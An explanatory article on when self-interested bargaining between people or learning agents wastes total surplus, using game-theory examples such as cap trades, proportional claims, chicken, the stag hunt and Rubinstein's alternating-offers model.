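# When Greedy Bargaining Between Learning Agents Reduces the Total Surplus

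## Surplus, shares and learning agents

In bargaining, two parties settle the terms of a deal that either could refuse. Both can gain from the deal, so they have a reason to cooperate, but they also compete over how to divide the gain. A party that pushes hard for a larger share can shrink the total gain, sometimes so much that both end up worse off than if neither had pushed. Economists and negotiation scholars have long studied this problem, and computer scientists now encounter it in programs that learn to negotiate by trial and error. An agent can be a person, a firm, a program or anything else that makes choices and does better or worse because of them.

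### A trade in two caps

Bill owns a blue cap but likes red caps better. Rose owns a red cap but likes blue caps better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives this example without specifying how much they value the caps, so this section assumes that each values the cap they start with at 10 dollars and the other's cap at 30.

The disagreement outcome is what each agent has if bargaining fails, which here is a cap worth 10 dollars. If they swap, each has a cap worth 30 dollars and has gained 20. The total surplus is the sum of both agents' gains compared with no deal, here 40 dollars, and an agent's share is the part of it that the agent receives.

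A straight swap splits the 40-dollar surplus evenly, but Rose might also ask Bill for money. If he paid her 5 dollars, she would gain 25 and he would gain 15. If he paid 15 dollars, she would gain 35 and he would gain 5. At 20 dollars, Bill would gain nothing and have no reason to trade away his blue cap. With any smaller payment, the trade still creates 40 dollars of surplus, and the payment only changes how they divide it.

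Economists call a deal Pareto-efficient if no other available deal would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. The swap is Pareto-efficient at all of those prices, including the lopsided ones. Not trading is inefficient because both agents could do better.

Efficiency is a weaker demand than it looks, because an efficient deal need not produce the largest total. The standard theory of bargaining contains a good example of this in its founding paper. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two men, Bill and Jack, who barter a handful of objects and have no money. Each object has one value for Bill and another for Jack, and Nash measured every deal by what it adds to the outcome of "no cooperation", which he set at zero. Three of the possible swaps look like this:

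| Jack receives | Bill receives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book, whip, bat | pen, toy, knife | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| book, whip, bat, ball | pen, toy, knife | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| book, whip, bat, ball | pen, toy | 6 | 7 | 13 |

All three are Pareto-efficient. The middle one is Nash's solution. He derived from a few conditions on what rational bargainers would accept that they should settle where the product of their gains is largest (12 times 5 is 60, against 56 and 42 for the other two). Weiß and Helmedag (2007) pointed out in *From Bilateral Barter to Money Exchange* that Bill then gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. This raises Jack's share but reduces the total. If Jack also keeps his knife, which is worth 2 to him and 6 to Bill, he gains another 2 and the total falls by 4.

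Money removes the difficulty. In Weiß and Helmedag's calculation, Bill can take the pen, the toy and the knife and give Jack the book and 5.5 units of cash. Bill then gains 12.5 and Jack 5.5, which is more than either gets in Nash's barter, and together they capture the full 18 units of surplus. So whether a dispute over shares reduces the total surplus can depend on what the parties have to pay each other with.

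Adding the agents' gains into a total surplus requires a common unit, such as money or the points in a game. Nash treated the scale on which each bargainer values outcomes as arbitrary, and numbers on two arbitrary scales have no meaningful sum.

### Creating value and claiming it

In any negotiation of this kind, the parties have to enlarge the surplus, which for Bill and Rose means finding out that each prefers the other's cap, and they have to divide it. Negotiation scholars call these tasks creating value and claiming value. In *Manager as Negotiator* (1986), Lax and Sebenius gave the conflict between the two its usual name, the negotiator's dilemma, and described a tension between "cooperative moves to create value and competitive moves to claim it". The University at Buffalo's *Creating & Claiming Value* (2022), a reading guide to their chapter, highlights the two claims that make this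 a dilemma, that claiming tactics can undermine the creation of value and that a negotiator who uses them can exploit one who is trying to create it.

In the caps example, if Bill admits that he would love a red cap, Rose learns that a swap is possible and that she can charge for it. So Bill may instead say that a red cap would be worth only 5 dollars to him. If that were true, he would lose 5 dollars on a straight swap and would need at least that much from Rose to agree. Rose would gain 20 dollars from a straight swap, so she may well pay him the 5 dollars, which would raise his gain from 20 to 25.

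But Rose can feign indifference too. If she tells the same story about the blue cap, each of them demands at least 5 dollars from the other. No price satisfies both demands, so unless somebody backs down, they lose the 40-dollar surplus. Two honest traders would have gained 20 dollars each, but an honest trader who meets a bluffer gains only 15, so honesty is not an obvious solution.

Bac (2001), in *On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations*, built a formal model of the same dilemma. One negotiator proposes clauses for a contract. A sincere clause creates value once both sides put in some effort. A misleading clause, which rests on hidden or doctored information, creates no value, benefits the proposer and harms the other side. The other side can accept a clause on trust, pay to inspect it first, or reject it without inspecting it. Bac showed that such negotiations can settle into a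 complete impasse even when beneficial deals exist and inspection is affordable, because the receiving side has good reason to expect a trick and so refuses everything. This result proves that the dilemma is coherent but gives little evidence of how common it is, since Bac also found outcomes in which the parties create value, especially in the later round.

Nash's bargainers do not face this dilemma. He assumed that each fully knows the other's tastes, and he thought it reasonable that two such rational people would agree on an efficient deal. Pretending not to want the red cap is useless against a partner who knows exactly what it is worth to you. When the dilemma comes from bluffing, it therefore depends on what the parties do not know about each other.

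The field that took up the dilemma mostly offers practical advice. The review *Negotiation Analysis* describes an approach that does not assume a fully rational opponent and puts less emphasis on predicting a single outcome. This is sensible if the aim is to help negotiators in practice, but specifying exactly when greed is beneficial, and to whom, requires the stricter vocabulary of game theory.

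### The prisoner's dilemma

A greedy agent, as the term is used here, chooses the claim or strategy that raises its own payoff and gives no weight to the other agent's payoff. It need not be hostile or dishonest, and it will accept a higher payoff for the other agent if its own doesn't fall.

Now change the rules for Bill and Rose. They can no longer haggle. Each decides alone, without seeing the other's choice, whether to give the cap away or keep it. Giving is the cooperative move and keeping is the greedy one. The table lists what each ends up with in dollars, Bill first:

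| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | R, R (30, 30) | S, T (0, 40) |
| **Bill keeps** | T, S (40, 0) | P, P (10, 10) |

The letters are the conventional ones. T, for temptation, is the payoff from being greedy against a cooperator. R, for reward, comes from mutual cooperation, and P, for punishment, from mutual greed. S is the sucker's payoff, which goes to someone who cooperates with a greedy agent. Any game of this shape in which T is greater than R, R greater than P, and P greater than S is a prisoner's dilemma. (In the original story two prisoners choose between silence and confession.)

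If Rose gives, Bill gets 40 dollars by keeping and 30 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 10 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping earns him 10 dollars more in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that does better than every alternative whatever the other agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument requires only that each player knows his own payoffs. Bill does not have to guess what Rose is thinking or what she likes.

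Rose reasons the same way, so both keep their caps. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both would prefer that both give, but neither can bring that about alone. Relative to the 20 dollars they started with between them, mutual giving creates a surplus of 40 dollars, a gift from only one side creates 20, and keeping both caps creates none.

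Dominance and equilibrium are different ideas, though they lead to the same outcome in this game. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have no dominant side to steer to, because the right choice for each depends on what the other does. Yet both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. When an agent has no dominant strategy, its best choice depends on what it expects its partner to do, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

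The table also leaves out most of what happens in a real negotiation. Bill would normally hand over his cap only in return for Rose's, so he would not end up with nothing. The claim that greedy bargaining has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs a separate argument.

### Agents that learn

The prisoner's dilemma began in early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to reach the equilibrium. The colleagues did not settle into playing greedily in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash commented that this did not show what was rational in a game played once. With a hundred rounds to play, a player can reward or punish the partner for earlier moves.

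A learning agent changes its behavior based on the results of its past actions. For software, the most common method is reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the agent observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect as much reward as it can over time. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. It learns this from the reward, so anything the reward leaves out has no direct effect on what it learns.

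That matters a good deal in bargaining, where the obvious reward is the agent's own share. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model, a program that reads and writes text, to buy goods from a second model that played the seller. Where a worthwhile deal exists, the buyer's reward for closing one is

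(budget − price) ÷ (budget − seller's cost).

The denominator is the total surplus, so the reward is the buyer's share of it. With a budget of 50 dollars, a seller's cost of 30 and an agreed price of 35, the buyer's reward is 0.75. If the negotiation ends without a deal, the reward is 0. The seller's gain adds nothing to the reward. During training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers, then went through a period of deadlock before it learned to close deals on good terms. The researchers present this as the negotiator's dilemma, though only the buyer was learning, since they held the seller's policy constant.

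When both sides learn, each one's counterpart keeps changing, so a lesson that Bill's program drew from last week's version of Rose's may be wrong about this week's. Self-play, a widely used way to train agents under these conditions, has an agent practise against copies or past versions of itself. Its most famous successes, as Zhang and colleagues recount, came in games such as Go, chess and poker, where it produced strategies better than those of human experts. In these games one player's win is another's loss, so there is no joint surplus to waste, and success in them is weak evidence that self-play would work well in trade.

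Training an agent against a copy of itself does not teach it to take the copy's reward into account when each copy earns only its own reward. In one game in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), language models trained by self-play learned to bid the highest for every item, even when the item was worth less to them than to their partner.

Agents also differ in how deeply they reason about their partner's mind. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others want and believe "theory of mind", and they describe its levels as orders. Suppose Rose has just turned down a straight swap. A zero-order agent tracks only its partner's behaviour: "Rose says no to a straight swap." A first-order agent models its partner's goals: "Rose says no because she wants some money as well." A second-order agent models what its partner thinks of it: "Rose says no because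 she thinks I am desperate for a red cap."

Each reading leads to a different next move. Zero-order Bill tries other offers until one works, and remembers which. First-order Bill works out what Rose wants and offers her a few dollars. Second-order Bill considers what Rose will infer about him from his next offer. He can use this honestly, to show her what he needs, or dishonestly, to seem uninterested in red caps. An agent's order measures the depth of its reasoning, not its generosity, so an agent of any order can be entirely greedy.

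Greed alone does not determine how a negotiation turns out. Rose can talk her price up to 15 dollars and still sell the caps, which preserves all 40 dollars of surplus. But if she and Bill both bluff and hold firm, the sale fails and the surplus is lost, even though each only wanted a better price. When does wanting a larger share reduce the total?

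## Greedy bargaining compared with the prisoner's dilemma

Greedy agents can waste surplus in two ways. One agent can claim goods that its partner values more, or both can hold out for better terms until they fail to reach a deal. Overclaiming is a prisoner's dilemma, but holding out is often a game of chicken, in which an agent that cares only about its own payoff will give in to a tough partner.

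### Claiming goods that the other agent values more

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, used a simple rule for dividing goods between two learning agents. Both agents know what each good is worth to each of them. They state their claims once, at the same moment, and cannot haggle afterwards. If an agent claims an amount p of a good and its partner claims o, the agent's reward from that good is

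p × v ÷ max(q, p + o),

where q is the quantity available (5 in their experiments), v is what the whole good is worth to the agent, and "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets. When the claims fit within the quantity available, each agent gets what it asked for. When they don't, the agents share the good in proportion to their claims. If the formula divided by the sum of the claims alone, two modest claims of 1 would have the same result as two claims of 5, and restraint would mean nothing.

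Now take two goods. Each agent values one of them at h (for high) and the other at l (for low), and the agents have opposite tastes. A cooperator claims all of its better good and none of the other. A greedy agent claims all of both. The payoffs then follow by arithmetic:

- Two cooperators each get the whole of their better good, so R = h.
- A greedy agent that meets a cooperator has its better good to itself and gets half of the other, so T = h + l/2.
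- The cooperator in that pair keeps only half of its better good, so S = h/2.
- Two greedy agents split both goods, so P = (h + l)/2.

With h = 5 and l = 1, the table looks like this, with the row agent's payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 5, 5 (total 10) | 2.5, 5.5 (total 8) |
| **Agent claims everything** | 5.5, 2.5 (total 8) | 3, 3 (total 6) |

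This is a prisoner's dilemma, since 5.5 > 5 > 3 > 2.5. Claiming everything raises an agent's own payoff by l/2, or 0.5, whatever its partner does, but lowers the partner's payoff by h/2, or 2.5. Each agent that turns greedy therefore lowers the total by 2. Every unit of both goods still goes to someone, so the whole loss comes from goods going to an agent that values them at 1 when the other agent values them at 5.

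Claiming an amount in between would not help an agent. As long as the claims fit within the quantity available, a larger claim gets more. Once they exceed it, the agent's fraction of the good is p ÷ (p + o), which still rises with its claim p. So in a single round, the dominant strategy is to claim the full quantity of every good the agent values.

An agent's gain from claiming everything can be tiny compared with the loss when both agents do so. When l = 0.1, each agent gains 0.05 by claiming everything, but two greedy agents end up with 2.55 each when they could have had 5. The incentive to claim everything disappears only when l = 0.

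At the other extreme, let h and l both equal 5. Claiming everything is still dominant, and against a cooperator it gives an agent 7.5 instead of 5. But the total is 10 in every cell of the table, so this is a constant-sum game. Greed can move value from one agent to the other but cannot reduce the total. If both agents are greedy, each gets 5, the same as if both had cooperated. The dilemma therefore exists only because the agents have different tastes, which also make trade worthwhile.

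Duque and colleagues used a slightly greedier cooperator in their experiments than the one above. It claims 5 of its better good and 1 of the other. When both agents cooperate, the claims on each good add up to 6, which is more than 5, so a sixth of each good goes to the agent that values it less. T, R, P and S become 4.67, 4.33, 3 and 2.67. The ranking is the same, so this is still a prisoner's dilemma, but two of these cooperators earn a total of 8.67 instead of the full 10.

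### Holding out for better terms

Under the proportional-claims rule, every negotiation ends in a division. Duque and colleagues added this feature; in the older negotiation game they adapted, agents that fail to agree by the last turn get nothing. Most real bargaining is more like the older game, since Bill cannot take half of Rose's cap just because he asked for it.

A small game with invented numbers shows what changes when the agents have to agree. Two agents have a pie of 10 to divide, and each can be tough or yield. If both yield, they get 5 each. If one is tough and the other yields, the tough agent gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both are tough, they quarrel until only a fraction f of the pie is left, then split it equally, so each gets 5f.

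| | Partner yields | Partner is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent yields** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Agent is tough** | 7, 3 | 5f, 5f |

Against a yielding partner, being tough earns 7 and yielding earns 5, so being tough is always better. Against a tough partner, being tough earns 5f and yielding earns 3, so being tough is better only if f is greater than 0.6. If f lies between 0.6 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If f is below 0.6, the payoffs rank T, R, S, P, and the game is chicken. As *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) explains, the name comes from a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who holds course longer wins a prize. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but if the other clearly won't, swerving is better than crashing.

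The more of the pie a quarrel destroys, the less the game resembles a prisoner's dilemma. If quarrelling destroys a fifth of the pie, a selfish agent will be tough no matter what it expects from its partner, but if quarrelling destroys the whole pie, the same agent will yield to a tough partner and take the 3. This makes "greedy" an unreliable label for the tough move in chicken, since an agent that gives no weight to anyone else's payoff may well be the one that yields.

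In general, the threshold is twice the fraction of the pie that the yielding agent keeps. It is 0.6 here because that agent keeps 30%. Harsher demands lower the threshold because they give the other side less reason to yield. If a tough agent left its partner only 10%, the threshold would fall to 0.2. If it left nothing, the partner would lose nothing by resisting, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma as long as any of the pie survived.

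A prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both agents are greedy. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) sets out that Chicken has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In each, one agent is tough and the other yields, so the total in the tough-or-yield game is the full 10. A pair that settles into either equilibrium wastes nothing, though the tough agent does much better than the other.

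The difficulty is deciding who yields. If nothing distinguishes the agents, there is a third equilibrium, in which each chooses at random with the same odds. Suppose that f is 0 and that each agent is tough with probability x. An agent that yields can expect

5(1 − x) + 3x = 5 − 2x,

and a tough one can expect 7(1 − x). For an agent to be willing to randomise, these must be equal, which happens at x = 0.4. Both agents are then tough 16% of the time and lose everything, so the expected total is 8.4.

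The same calculation for other values of f gives x = 0.4 ÷ (1 − f), until toughness becomes certain at f = 0.6:

| Fraction of the pie that survives a quarrel | Game | Chance that each agent is tough | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant-sum | 100% | 10 |
| 0.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 8 |
| 0.6 | Borderline | 100% | 6 |
| 0.3 | Chicken | 57% | 7.7 |
| 0 | Chicken | 40% | 8.4 |

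The expected total is lowest at middling values of f. Agents avoid a ruinous quarrel often enough that they lose less, on average, than they would in a moderately costly quarrel where conceding would leave either one worse off. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes chicken as only a weak social dilemma. That fits the case where f is 0, but when f is just under 0.6 the agents lose nearly 40% of the pie, about as much as they would in a prisoner's dilemma just above the threshold. The calculation also assumes that both agents correctly estimate how likely the other is to yield. Two agents that each wrongly expect the other to yield will lose the most when f is 0.

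Bill and Rose's earlier bargaining over the caps was a game of chicken. Each could bluff or be honest, and T, R, S and P were 25, 20, 15 and 0 dollars, so a selfish trader who knew that the other would bluff and hold firm should have been honest. In the equilibrium with random choices, each bluffs a quarter of the time and the expected surplus is 37.5 dollars out of 40. When they instead had to decide separately whether to give their caps away, they faced a prisoner's dilemma, although their tastes were the same and only the rules had changed.

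In chicken, an agent also benefits from convincing its partner that it will never back down, because the partner's best reply is then to yield. This doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where the partner would be greedy anyway. Real cases can have features of both games. In the simulations in *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015), the simplest software traders generally earned more by adapting to their partners more slowly, which the paper calls a dilemma "similar to the prisoner's dilemma". But the game also looks like chicken in one respect. Adapting slowly stopped helping against a partner that never adapted, because two such traders can keep repeating incompatible offers.

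### What one greedy agent costs

In the proportional-claims game, a single greedy agent reduces the total from 10 to 8. In the tough-or-yield game, a single tough agent takes 2 from its partner, but the total stays at 10. Surplus is lost only if both agents are tough.

Formal definitions of a social dilemma are sensitive to this difference. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, required four things of a game with two moves:

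1. R is greater than P, so both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual greed.
2. R is greater than S, so cooperating with a cooperator is better than being exploited.
3. 2R is greater than T + S, so two cooperators have a larger total than a cooperator and a greedy agent.
4. T is greater than R, or P is greater than S, or both, so there is some reason not to cooperate.

The proportional-claims game meets all four conditions. The tough-or-yield game fails the third at every value of f, because 2R and T + S are both 10. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, use a similar condition in their definition, which requires that every switch from cooperation to greed lower the total, whatever the other agents do. They call a dilemma strict if greed also always benefits the agent, and partial if it does so only against some choices by the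 others.

The tough-or-yield game is not a social dilemma under either definition, even when its payoffs rank exactly as in a prisoner's dilemma. That classification is reasonable when only one agent is tough, but it is odd when both are, because together they can destroy most of the surplus.

The difference also affects what would fix the problem. Willis and colleagues studied contracts in which agents promise each other a fixed fraction of their future rewards, and calculated the largest fraction each agent can keep before greed becomes worthwhile again. For a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which greed increases an agent's reward by 1 and reduces its partner's by 3, that fraction is three quarters.

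Their method gives a value of five sixths for the proportional-claims game. Greed there raises the agent's reward by 0.5 and lowers its partner's by 2.5, so an agent that keeps five sixths of its own reward and receives a sixth of its partner's breaks even. A small share in each other's rewards is enough to prevent a loss of 40% of the total. Computer scientists often describe such losses by the "price of anarchy", the ratio between the best possible total and the total in the worst equilibrium, which is 10 to 6 here. But Willis and colleagues point out that such ratios are of little help in working out how to reach the better outcome.

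In the tough-or-yield game, the fraction falls to one half. Being tough with a partner that yields moves 2 from that partner to the tough agent, so it stops being profitable only when each agent receives half of everything the other earns. Even then, the agent is indifferent between being tough and yielding. Someone who cares only about the total has no objection to a hard bargain if the other side accepts it, but would refuse to answer toughness with toughness, because that reduces the total.

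### When greed is not the problem

Bargains can also fail between agents who have no wish to exploit each other. Suppose Bill and Rose have agreed on a straight swap, but each has to spend 5 dollars travelling to a market to make it. If both go, each gains 15 dollars after paying for the trip. If only Bill goes, he loses 5 dollars and Rose gains nothing. If both stay at home, neither gains or loses anything. Staying at home is the uncooperative move, but neither of them profits from it at the other's expense.

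This is a stag hunt, in which R is the highest payoff and S the lowest. In the usual story, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a smaller animal alone. It is an equilibrium for both to go to the market, and also for both to stay at home. Bill should go if he thinks Rose is more than 25% likely to be there, because he gains 15 dollars if she is and loses 5 if she isn't.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for not cooperating, greed and fear. Greed means that T is greater than R, so a player gains more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with one. Fear means that P is greater than S, so cooperating with an uncooperative partner is worse than not cooperating. Chicken involves only greed, the stag hunt involves only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma involves both. The book *The Stag Hunt* describes the stag hunt as a "tension between risk and mutual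 benefit" and treats it as a question of trust. De Weerd and colleagues count negotiation as a mixed-motive situation but not the stag hunt, because both players in a stag hunt want the same outcome. A reliable promise to turn up would solve Bill and Rose's problem, and neither would need to care more about the other.

An experiment in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) supports treating these failures differently. In several games, a "planning agent" learned to reward and punish two other learning agents so that they would cooperate. In one version, the planner could only redistribute rewards, taking from one agent whatever it gave the other. This version worked best in chicken and worst in the stag hunt. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* hypothesizes that agents in chicken already have reason to avoid mutual greed, so the planner only has to make one-sided greed unprofitable,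 which it can do by moving rewards between them, whereas in the stag hunt it would have to make mutual cooperation more attractive or mutual defection less so, which it cannot do by redistribution alone.

In some games, the selfish choice is also the best one for the pair. This happens under the proportional-claims rule if each agent finds its lesser good a nuisance to store, so that l is −1. T, R, P and S are then 4.5, 5, 2 and 2.5. A selfish agent claims only its better good, whatever its partner does, and the total is the full 10, so telling the agents to be less selfish would serve no purpose. Game theorists call a game a harmony game when cooperation is dominant, and *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* notes that such games pose no dilemma.

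The selfish choice can also be to refuse a trade that would leave both people worse off. Suppose Bill and Rose each already own the cap they prefer, and each values their own cap at 30 dollars and the other's at 10. As before, they decide separately whether to give their caps away. If both keep their caps, each has 30 dollars' worth, and if both give, each has 10. Someone who keeps a cap and receives the other has 40, and someone who gives and receives nothing has 0. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) calls this ranking, T > P > R > S, deadlock. Keeping is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it also produces the largest total, 60 dollars.

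An observer who sees only that two people refused to trade can't tell whether they were in a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma. That depends on how much each person values the caps, which bargainers often have reason to hide. So we can't conclude from a failed negotiation alone that greed wasted any surplus.

### Telling the games apart

The four payoffs in a symmetric game with two moves can be ranked in 24 orders if there are no ties. Swapping the names of the moves turns each order into another that describes the same game, so there are twelve distinct games. *Game theory in models of pedestrian room evacuation* (2013) credits the catalogue of these games to Guyer and Rapoport (1966), and counts eight as trivial and four as social dilemmas. A game with a greedy move and a cooperative move is therefore not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma.

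To tell whether one of the bargaining games above is a prisoner's dilemma, it is enough to check whether greed gives an agent a higher payoff than cooperation against a cooperator, whether it does so against a greedy agent, and whether both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual greed.

| Does greed pay against a cooperator? (T > R) | Does greed pay against a greedy agent? (P > S) | Is mutual cooperation better than mutual greed? (R > P) | Game | Example |
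|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma | Proportional claims with h = 5 and l = 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Chicken | Bluffing over the caps |
| No | Yes | Yes | Stag hunt | Travelling to the market |
| No | No | Yes | Harmony | Proportional claims with l = −1 |
| Yes | Yes | No, it is worse | Deadlock | Each already owns the better cap |
| Yes | Yes | No, they are equal | Constant-sum, if T + S = 2R | Proportional claims with h = l |

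Chicken also requires R to be greater than S. Otherwise an agent would rather yield to a tough partner than have both yield, and the pair would do best by choosing opposite moves. A single greedy agent reduces the total surplus if T + S is less than 2R. If the two are equal, that agent only takes surplus from its partner, and the total falls only when both are greedy.

Real negotiators have many possible strategies, so researchers must decide which ones count as greedy before making any of these comparisons. Leibo and colleagues developed a way to do this for learning agents. In Gathering, one of their games, two neural networks collect apples on a grid and can fire a beam at each other. An agent hit twice is removed for a while, which leaves the apples to its rival. Agents learned to fire rarely when they trained where apples were plentiful or removal was brief, but became aggressive where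 apples were scarce and removal lasted longer. The researchers then paired peaceful and aggressive agents in every combination and averaged their rewards to get T, R, P and S.

Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Their explanation for why P exceeded S closely matches the threshold in the tough-or-yield game. Two aggressive agents take turns knocking each other out, so each still gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent with an aggressive rival never does. Enough of the surplus therefore survives the fight to make fighting back worthwhile. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey and earn more if both are nearby at the capture. The same procedure found prisoner's dilemmas, chicken and stag hunts in Wolfpack, depending on the settings.

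The procedure would work just as well for software that bargains, but the result depends on which agents the researcher picks to represent cooperation. In Duque and colleagues' game, for example, the cooperator's extra claim of 1 changed three of the four payoffs, though not their ranking. In a game close to a threshold, a similar choice of cooperator could change the classification.

A payoff table also leaves out how hard each strategy is to learn. Leibo and colleagues found prisoner's dilemmas in both of their games, yet giving the agents larger neural networks made them more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation was that larger networks were better able to learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. If the same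 is true of bargaining, whether more capable agents waste more surplus will depend partly on which is harder to learn, driving a hard bargain or finding a good trade.

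## How bargaining wastes surplus, and when selfish bargainers waste none

A payoff table shows how much surplus a pair of strategies loses, but not how the loss happens. Suppose Rose is selling Bill her bicycle, which is worth $50 to her and $90 to him. A sale would create a surplus of $40. Haggling over the terms can waste surplus in four ways.

The simplest way to waste surplus is deadlock. If Rose refuses to take less than 80 dollars, Bill refuses to pay more than 60, and neither gives way, they lose the whole 40-dollar surplus. Delay can also waste surplus. If they take four weeks to settle on 70 dollars, and Bill spends 5 dollars a week on bus fares while he waits, they lose half of it.

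Goods can also end up with the agent who values them less. Rose has a pump worth 2 dollars to her and 12 to Bill. Because she conceded on the price, she insists on keeping the pump, and Bill has no cash left to buy it. That wastes 10 dollars, even if both know he would get more use out of it.

Finally, agents can hide or misstate what they want. Bill would pay up to 15 dollars for Rose's bicycle lock, which is worth 5 to her, but he doesn't ask about it because he is afraid of looking keen. They lose another 10 dollars of surplus.

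The pump and the lock are harder to spot than deadlock or delay because Bill and Rose reached a deal. A researcher who counted only completed deals would miss both losses.

### Two selfish agents who agree at once

Agents can want better terms without wasting any surplus. The standard example is a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) compares its procedure to haggling in a street market. Two agents have a pie of size 1 to divide. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer one period later. They can keep alternating offers forever. Each agent cares only about its own share, and a share that arrives one period later is worth d times as much to it, where d is a number between 0 and 1.

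Let x be the share that an agent gets when it is its turn to propose. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one period later and gets x then, which is worth dx now. It will therefore accept dx and nothing less. The proposer has no reason to offer more, so it offers dx and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − dx, which gives x = 1/(1 + d).

The responder gets d/(1 + d). If d is 0.9, the proposer gets 0.526 and the responder gets 0.474. Refusing would give the responder 0.526 a period later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 today, so the responder gains nothing by holding out. The agents agree on the first offer and waste none of the surplus.

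This derivation assumes that a proposer can expect the same x in every round. Binmore and colleagues give a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton without this assumption. Let M be the most that a proposer gets in any equilibrium and m the least. A responder who refuses gets at most dM, so it accepts anything above that, and the proposer gets at least 1 − dM. Refusing also gets the responder at least dm, so the proposer gets at most 1 − dm. Together, these inequalities show that m is at least 1/(1 + d) and M is at most 1/(1 + d). Since M cannot be smaller than m, both equal 1/(1 + d), and only one equilibrium split is possible.

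"Equilibrium" here means subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than the equilibrium used for the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's strategy must be its best choice at every stage the negotiation could reach, including stages it never reaches. This rules out empty threats. If Rose announces that she will refuse anything below 0.8, Bill can ignore her, because once he has offered her 0.474, she does better by taking it.

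An agent with an advantage can still get a larger share. When a proposer with a d of 0.9 faces a responder with a d of 0.8, the more patient proposer gets 0.714 and the responder gets 0.286. An alternative deal can also help an agent, but only if it is good enough. When both agents have a d of 0.9, a responder with an alternative worth 0.3 gains nothing from it, because it already gets 0.474. If the alternative were worth 0.6, the proposer would have to offer 0.6. In all of these cases, the agents still agree immediately.

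The result that selfish bargainers waste no surplus depends mostly on three premises. The agents know how much a deal is worth to each other, so the proposer can calculate the smallest offer that the responder will accept. Delay would shrink the pie's value, which gives both a reason to settle now, and because they do, no value is lost. Both can also work out what would follow a refusal. If Rose wrongly believes that Bill will accept 0.3, she offers 0.3, he refuses, and the pie loses a tenth of its value before he makes a counter-offer.

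Whether agents waste surplus also depends on the kind of delay cost. If each period of delay costs both agents the same fixed amount c, instead of a fraction of what they receive, Rubinstein's model has many equilibria. Binmore and colleagues report that if c is at most a third of the pie, the agents refuse one or more offers before settling in some of these equilibria. These delays can persist even if the agents can make offers very quickly. Binmore and colleagues therefore question the common suggestion that rational bargainers with complete information must reach an efficient deal when bargaining costs are negligible.

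Delay can also occur when the agents choose what to do to each other while they disagree, as a union does when it decides whether to strike during wage talks. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, added such choices to Rubinstein's model and found that fully rational agents with perfect information may still take time to agree.

### Coase's argument

Rubinstein's result depends on a particular order of offers. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, had already given a more general reason to expect selfish people to find an efficient deal. In his example, a farmer spends 10 dollars to grow a crop worth 12, earning 2. A neighbour's cattle then trample 3 dollars' worth of it. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, the farmer still earns 2 dollars and has no reason to stop planting. But the two of them now spend a total of 13 dollars on a crop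 worth only 12.

The cattle-raiser would pay anything under 3 dollars to have the land left idle, and the farmer would accept anything over 2. The price depends on how shrewdly each bargains, but at any price in that range the farmer stops planting and together they save a dollar. If the law instead didn't make the cattle-raiser pay for crop damage, the farmer would lose a dollar by planting, so he would stop without being paid and the land would still end up idle.

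Selfish people have a reason to look for a better deal whenever an arrangement is inefficient. According to the Coase theorem, as stated in Medema's (2020) history of the idea, rational agents will allocate resources efficiently if transactions cost nothing, whoever holds the rights at the start. Coase's argument does not rely on alternating offers or on any formula for the split. If Bill had money and could bargain with Rose for free, she would not keep the pump.

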